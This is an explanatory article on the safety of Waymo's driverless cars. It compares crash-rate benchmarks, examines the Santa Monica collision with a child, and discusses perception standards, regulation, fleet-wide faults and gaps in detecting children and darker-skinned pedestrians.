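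To build the benchmark, Waymo's researchers took police records of crashes in the same counties, left out motorways, and divided the number of crashes by the estimated miles that people drove. They raised the injury figure on the assumption that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to police. They also gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes per mile. They could not adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

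Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage would shrink only from 82 to 74 per cent.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, took the opposite approach to unreported crashes. For their preprint, *Rise of the machines*, they read descriptions of 736 crashes involving Level 4 vehicles from several companies and set aside the 78 per cent that seemed too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police. They counted doubtful cases as reportable, which tends to make the robotaxis look less safe. Of the remaining crashes, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars.

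| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo cars | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Difference | 82% lower | 81% lower |
| Crashes involving pedestrians | 7, against about 93 expected | 1, against about 4 expected |

The institute worked independently but had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate for crashes of every severity combined was 68 per cent below the human rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 60 to 75 per cent. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix and 71 per cent in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its rate was 3 per cent higher than the human rate.

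The 82 and 81 per cent figures are close, but the estimates of human crash rates behind them differ widely. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the gap. Much of the rest probably arises because Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the dense city centre, whereas the institute averaged over the whole urban area. Waymo's weighting makes sense if its cars do spend their time on the riskier streets. But the company's San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 47 per cent below even the 1.27 figure. It seems safe to conclude that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes there than human drivers, but the company's figure of 90 per cent fewer depends heavily on how it built the benchmark.

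Two other differences could make the robotaxis look safer than they are. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the institute's 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. However, Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer crashes in which an airbag went off, and its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. Waymo's cars are also newer than the average car. The company cites a study that the insurer Swiss Re conducted with it, covering 25 million miles. The study found 90 per cent fewer injury claims than for human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years.

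The pedestrian figures are based on few crashes. If Waymo's benchmark of 93 is exactly right, seven crashes are compatible with a reduction of about 84 to 97 per cent, which is still a large improvement. Teoh and colleagues counted only one pedestrian crash and could not rule out a rate higher than the human one, because their interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from 0.03 to 1.69. For cyclists the ratio was 1.19, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, so the earlier data gave no evidence that cyclists benefited.

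Waymo's crash data give some support to the worry about other people's expectations. Its cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles rear-ended them only 40 per cent less often, and that reduction could be due to chance. A robotaxi might surprise the driver behind by braking for something that driver hasn't noticed. But a car has limited control over whether another vehicle hits it from behind, so a smaller improvement would be likely even if its behaviour surprised nobody.

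These results do not apply to other companies. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 reportable crashes of driverless Cruise cars, two of them involving pedestrians. They judged that the Cruise car was or may have been the main contributor in 22 per cent of these crashes, compared with 16 per cent for Waymo. They could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise because only Waymo had published enough mileage data. No national rule in America requires companies to report how far their driverless cars travel.

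Crash records also can't show how much of Waymo's advantage comes from perception. A car that never speeds or drives drunk could have fewer crashes than people even if it were worse at recognising objects. The records are evidence against the claim that perceiving objects differently makes Waymo's cars less safe overall, but they don't show that the difference is harmless.

### How many miles a claim about deaths would need

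Waymo does not claim a lower death rate than human drivers, because it has not yet driven far enough. A simple calculation called the rule of three shows how far would be enough. If deaths occur independently at a rate of $r$ per mile, the chance of none in $n$ miles is $e^{-rn}$, which falls to 5 per cent when $rn$ is about 3. After $n$ miles without a death, one can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that

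$$r<\frac{3}{n}$$

In America, about 1.1 people died per 100 million miles of driving in 2025, according to federal early estimates. To show a lower rate than that, a company would need

$$n=\frac{3}{1.1\times10^{-8}}\approx 273\text{ million miles}$$

with no deaths at all. Waymo has driven almost exactly that distance, but people have died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and someone in another car was killed. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe hit the back of a Waymo and died after a second car struck him. Neither account suggests that the Waymo car misperceived anything, but a comparison that ignores fault has to include both. With two deaths, the 3 in the formula becomes 6.3, and the distance rises to about 570 million miles.

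The national rate is not a very good comparison, however, because it includes motorways and country roads. It also counts people killed, while studies of robotaxis usually count vehicles involved. Teoh and colleagues recorded 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles on city roads, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. To make the claim against that benchmark, a company would need 136 million miles without a fatal crash, or about 286 million with two. If Waymo had been in only two fatal crashes by mid-2026, it was close to being able to make the claim, at least for the cities it serves.

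Even then, it would have shown only that its cars do better than the average driver. As Teoh and colleagues point out, that average includes drivers who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. A car could be safer than that average and still hit someone a careful driver would have avoided.

### The child in Santa Monica

This distinction mattered in the January 2026 collision outside a school in Santa Monica. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the fullest official account, though its findings are preliminary. At about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo car that had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school was travelling at 17 mph in clear weather. It was passing five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane for a stop sign. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last vehicle in the queue, went around its front, and ran across the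 road from behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The car braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the regulator's investigation five days after the collision, instead describes her running from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB based its version on video from the school and the car. Car doors are also especially likely to open in a queue outside a school.

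Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. According to the company's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB gives the speed before braking but not the speed at impact, and has not yet determined a probable cause.

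Waymo does not name the model, but it is probably NIEON, from Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022). NIEON represents an ideal driver who is unimpaired and always has eyes on the conflict. Its response time depends on how quickly a situation turns from normal to plainly dangerous, because people react faster when the change is abrupt. Waymo estimated this relationship from how real drivers responded when they were watching the road. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that the company can make the model stricter or more lenient by shifting the response time, which is like choosing a faster or slower group of people.

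If the car and the human both approach at 17 mph and brake at 7 metres per second squared, the claim implies that the human starts braking roughly 0.3 seconds after the car. The car needs 3.6 metres to slow to 6 mph, and the human needs 1.3 metres to slow to 14 mph. The human therefore starts braking about 2.3 metres later, a distance covered in 0.3 seconds at 17 mph. That delay is believable, but every tenth of a second in the assumed response time changes the human's impact speed by about 2 mph, so the 14 mph figure needs a range around it.

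Others could check the claim only if Waymo published when the girl first became visible, when and how hard the car braked, and what response time the model used. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former federal adviser on vehicle safety, asked the company to release the video, including footage of what the child was doing before she emerged.

Koopman (2026) replies in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that such a model starts too late. It measures how a driver responds once the child is visible, but a careful driver would have been more cautious before that. He told Axios that older drivers have slower reflexes than young ones but much better safety records.

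The same rough figures support him. If the attentive human took one second to respond, the girl must have appeared about 8.9 metres from the point of impact. A driver with the same response time travelling at 13 mph would have needed about 8.2 metres to react and stop. Response times of 0.8 or 1.2 seconds give similar results. So a person driving 4 mph slower than the car would probably not have hit her, even with slower reactions.

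It is harder to say whether a careful person would have been driving at 13 mph. The car was well below the 25 mph speed limit and had left a 15 mph zone only about 12 metres before the point of impact. NHTSA intends to examine whether it kept to the posted limits. Researchers could reconstruct the street in a driving simulator and have attentive people set off from the stop sign in front of the school. Letting them choose their own speed would test their caution, which Waymo's comparison leaves out, as well as their reflexes.

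Nothing published so far suggests that the software failed to recognise the girl. It may have been worse than a person at inferring risk from the queue of cars before she appeared.

### Requiring a machine to recognise what people can

Regulators could set a human standard for perception itself. Boyue Caroline Hu and colleagues proposed one in their 2022 paper "If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System". Under their rule, a change to an image that does not affect a person's decision should not affect the machine's either.

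The method starts with people. The researchers altered photographs in eight ways, such as changing the brightness or adding blur, and had about 2,000 people identify what was in them. They measured how much each alteration had changed the visible information, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found the point $t$ at which human accuracy began to suffer. A network $f$ then has to meet a requirement of this form:

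$$\text{if }\Delta(x,x')\le t,\ \text{ then }\ \text{accuracy of } f \text{ on } x' \ \ge\ \text{accuracy of } f \text{ on } x$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x'$ is the altered one and $\Delta$ is the amount of visible change. Another version of the requirement is that the network give both images the same label, whether or not that label is correct. Testers check the requirement on a large sample of images. Hu and colleagues did this with 13 well-known networks and found weaknesses that existing tests had missed.

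This method is useful because it can catch a fault before anybody is hurt, and it directly targets the errors raised in the argument about unlike perception. But it has been tested on altered photographs, not on a sofa in the road or an officer's hand signals, and it sets no standard for machines in conditions where people fail. Drivers facing glare at night missed nearly every pedestrian dressed in black. A car that did the same could match human performance and still be unacceptable.

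In *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture*, Salay and Czarnecki (2022) propose copying the way people classify objects. They argue that a network trained only on images can never be perfectly accurate, because categories such as "cyclist" depend on more than looks. A cyclist is someone who propels a wheeled vehicle by their own effort, and some unusual vehicles will always fit this description but look like nothing in the training set.

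Their design therefore has two processes:

1. A fast network labels the object from its visual features and estimates how confident it is.
2. If confidence is low and there is time, a slower reasoning program considers other labels and puts yes-or-no questions to fast networks. If flowers cover a bicycle's frame, for example, it can identify the flowers and work out that they make no difference to whether someone is cycling.

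When there is no time to reason, the fast network passes on a set of labels instead of its single best guess. Salay and Czarnecki give the example of a person walking a bicycle, for whom the network's probabilities are 0.55 for cyclist, 0.40 for pedestrian and 0.05 for car. Its best guess, cyclist, would be wrong. But the probabilities for cyclist and pedestrian add up to 0.95, so the car should choose an action that is safe for both. If the probabilities are accurate, that action will be safe at least 95 per cent of the time.

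In Tempe, this would have been better than switching between labels, but the guarantee has limits. A failure rate of up to 5 per cent is far too high when people are in the road, and raising the threshold above 0.95 would add "car" to the set and make a suitable action harder to find. There may be no action that is safe for every label. The probabilities are also least reliable for unfamiliar objects, which is when they matter most. Salay and Czarnecki describe a design, not a working system, and they acknowledge that there is little evidence that people act cautiously in this way when rushed. In gambling experiments, time pressure sometimes made people take more risks.

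### Judging a machine by its results

The alternative is to judge a car only by how safely it drives, regardless of how it perceives things. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* compares three possible standards: the average human driver, Waymo's ideally attentive human driver, and the "careful and competent" human driver Koopman prefers, who also adjusts to the context.

British law uses the last of these. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The principles must also aim to make Britain's roads safer overall than they would otherwise be. The Act does not require a vehicle to recognise objects as a person does. The government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

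The original 2021 version of UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, applies a similar idea through a numerical model of a competent and careful driver responding to a car cutting in. This driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g. The automated system must avoid any collision that the model driver would have avoided. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) links "careful" to perceiving a risk in time. In the regulation, however, the risk is a vehicle that is already cutting in, so the model has the same limitation as Waymo's and would not slow down for a school.

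The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, require that the vehicle pose no greater overall risk than a manually driven one in a comparable service. They give an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. At an average of 20 mph, that is 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, less than half the American rate. Manufacturers must also show that the vehicle detects and responds to other road users, but the rules do not measure this against human recognition.

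Two international standards address how developers should manage these risks. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate, as when a camera doesn't work well in low sun. Developers look for conditions that could trigger such a failure, reduce the risk, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, takes a similar approach to machine learning, including the choice of training data. Neither sets a pass mark based on human perception. A company could use Hu and colleagues' method as part of its evidence under either standard, but neither requires it.

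The rules are therefore based mostly on results, which seems right for deciding whether a car should be on the road at all. A car that avoids many more crashes than people do should not fail because it avoids them in an unfamiliar way. But results come in slowly, and a good average can hide a serious weakness. Koopman estimates that Waymo's cars may have been about ten times worse than human drivers around stopped school buses, although he does not show the calculation. Tests like those of Hu and colleagues could expose some of these weaknesses earlier, which is a good reason to require them as well.

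### Faults that every car shares

A company's cars normally run much the same software, so if one car makes a mistake, the others are likely to make it in the same situation. That is why Waymo's recalls over school buses and flooded roads each covered thousands of cars. Human drivers make mistakes too, but a flaw in how one person drives does not quickly spread to thousands of others.

Shared faults can change the danger without changing the number of failures per mile. If 3,000 cars each fail on one day in 3,000 and the failures are unrelated, about one car fails each day, and people can deal with it. If they all share a fault that a rare condition triggers everywhere at once, nothing happens for years and then all 3,000 fail on one day. A mild form of this happened in San Francisco when the November rain stopped several Waymo cars.

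The usual confidence intervals for crash statistics, including Waymo's, assume that crashes occur independently. If a single fault can cause many crashes, the true uncertainty is greater. A shared fault that nothing has triggered yet also doesn't appear in the crash record.

New software makes this harder. Waymo's figures combine all the versions it has used, because splitting them up would leave too few crashes to compare. Over two million miles, a new release would be expected to have 1.3 injury crashes at Waymo's usual rate and 2.7 if it were twice as dangerous, which is too small a difference to detect. Waymo therefore has to rely on testing each version before release, and the school bus recall shows that this testing can miss a harmful change.

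The corresponding advantage is that a company can correct its whole fleet at once, which is impossible with human drivers. The benefit depends on whether the correction works, and in the school bus case the violations continued after the first correction.

### Children and people with darker skin

An average can also hide differences in how well a car detects different groups of people. In 2019 Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern had people sort the pedestrians in a large set of American street photographs into lighter-skinned and darker-skinned groups, and ran standard detectors on the photographs. The detectors did about 5 percentage points worse on the darker-skinned group, and neither the time of day nor partly hidden pedestrians fully explained the gap.

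Xinyue Li and colleagues later tested eight pedestrian detectors on four sets of street images. The detectors missed children more often than adults, by about 20 percentage points on average. The first version of the study, from 2023, also reported that the detectors missed darker-skinned people more often than lighter-skinned people, by 7.5 points. The revised version emphasises age as the main problem, so the evidence of a gap is stronger for age than for skin colour.

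Size is probably part of the reason. Suppose a detector can only recognise people who appear at least 50 pixels tall, and a 1.7-metre adult appears that tall at 34 metres. A 1.2-metre child would have to be within 24 metres. At 30 mph, the car covers the ten-metre difference in about three quarters of a second. Children are also rare in driving datasets. David Fernández Llorca and colleagues labelled the people in several widely used ones and found few children and few wheelchair users. More pictures of children would help with the shortage, but the size problem requires sharper cameras or another sensor.

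All these studies used research detectors that worked only from camera images, so they do not show that any robotaxi has the same gaps. Skin colour should make little difference to lidar, though a child still reflects fewer pulses than an adult. Cars that rely entirely on cameras do not have lidar as a backup, so published tests of them matter more.

Waymo's crash records cannot show whether its cars are less safe for children or darker-skinned people. The records include only seven injured pedestrians, too few to compare by age or skin colour, and nobody knows how many people in either group the cars have passed safely. A company could test this directly by comparing how far away its cars first detect people from each group on ordinary journeys. This would provide millions of observations without relying on injuries.

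Human drivers do not treat everyone alike either. In a 2015 experiment in Portland, Oregon, Tara Goddard and colleagues had black and white men wait at the same pedestrian crossing. The black men waited about a third longer, and twice as many cars passed them before one stopped. The drivers had presumably seen the men and chosen not to stop. A self-driving car can't yield to someone its detector misses, but engineers can measure the gap in detection between groups and retrain the network.
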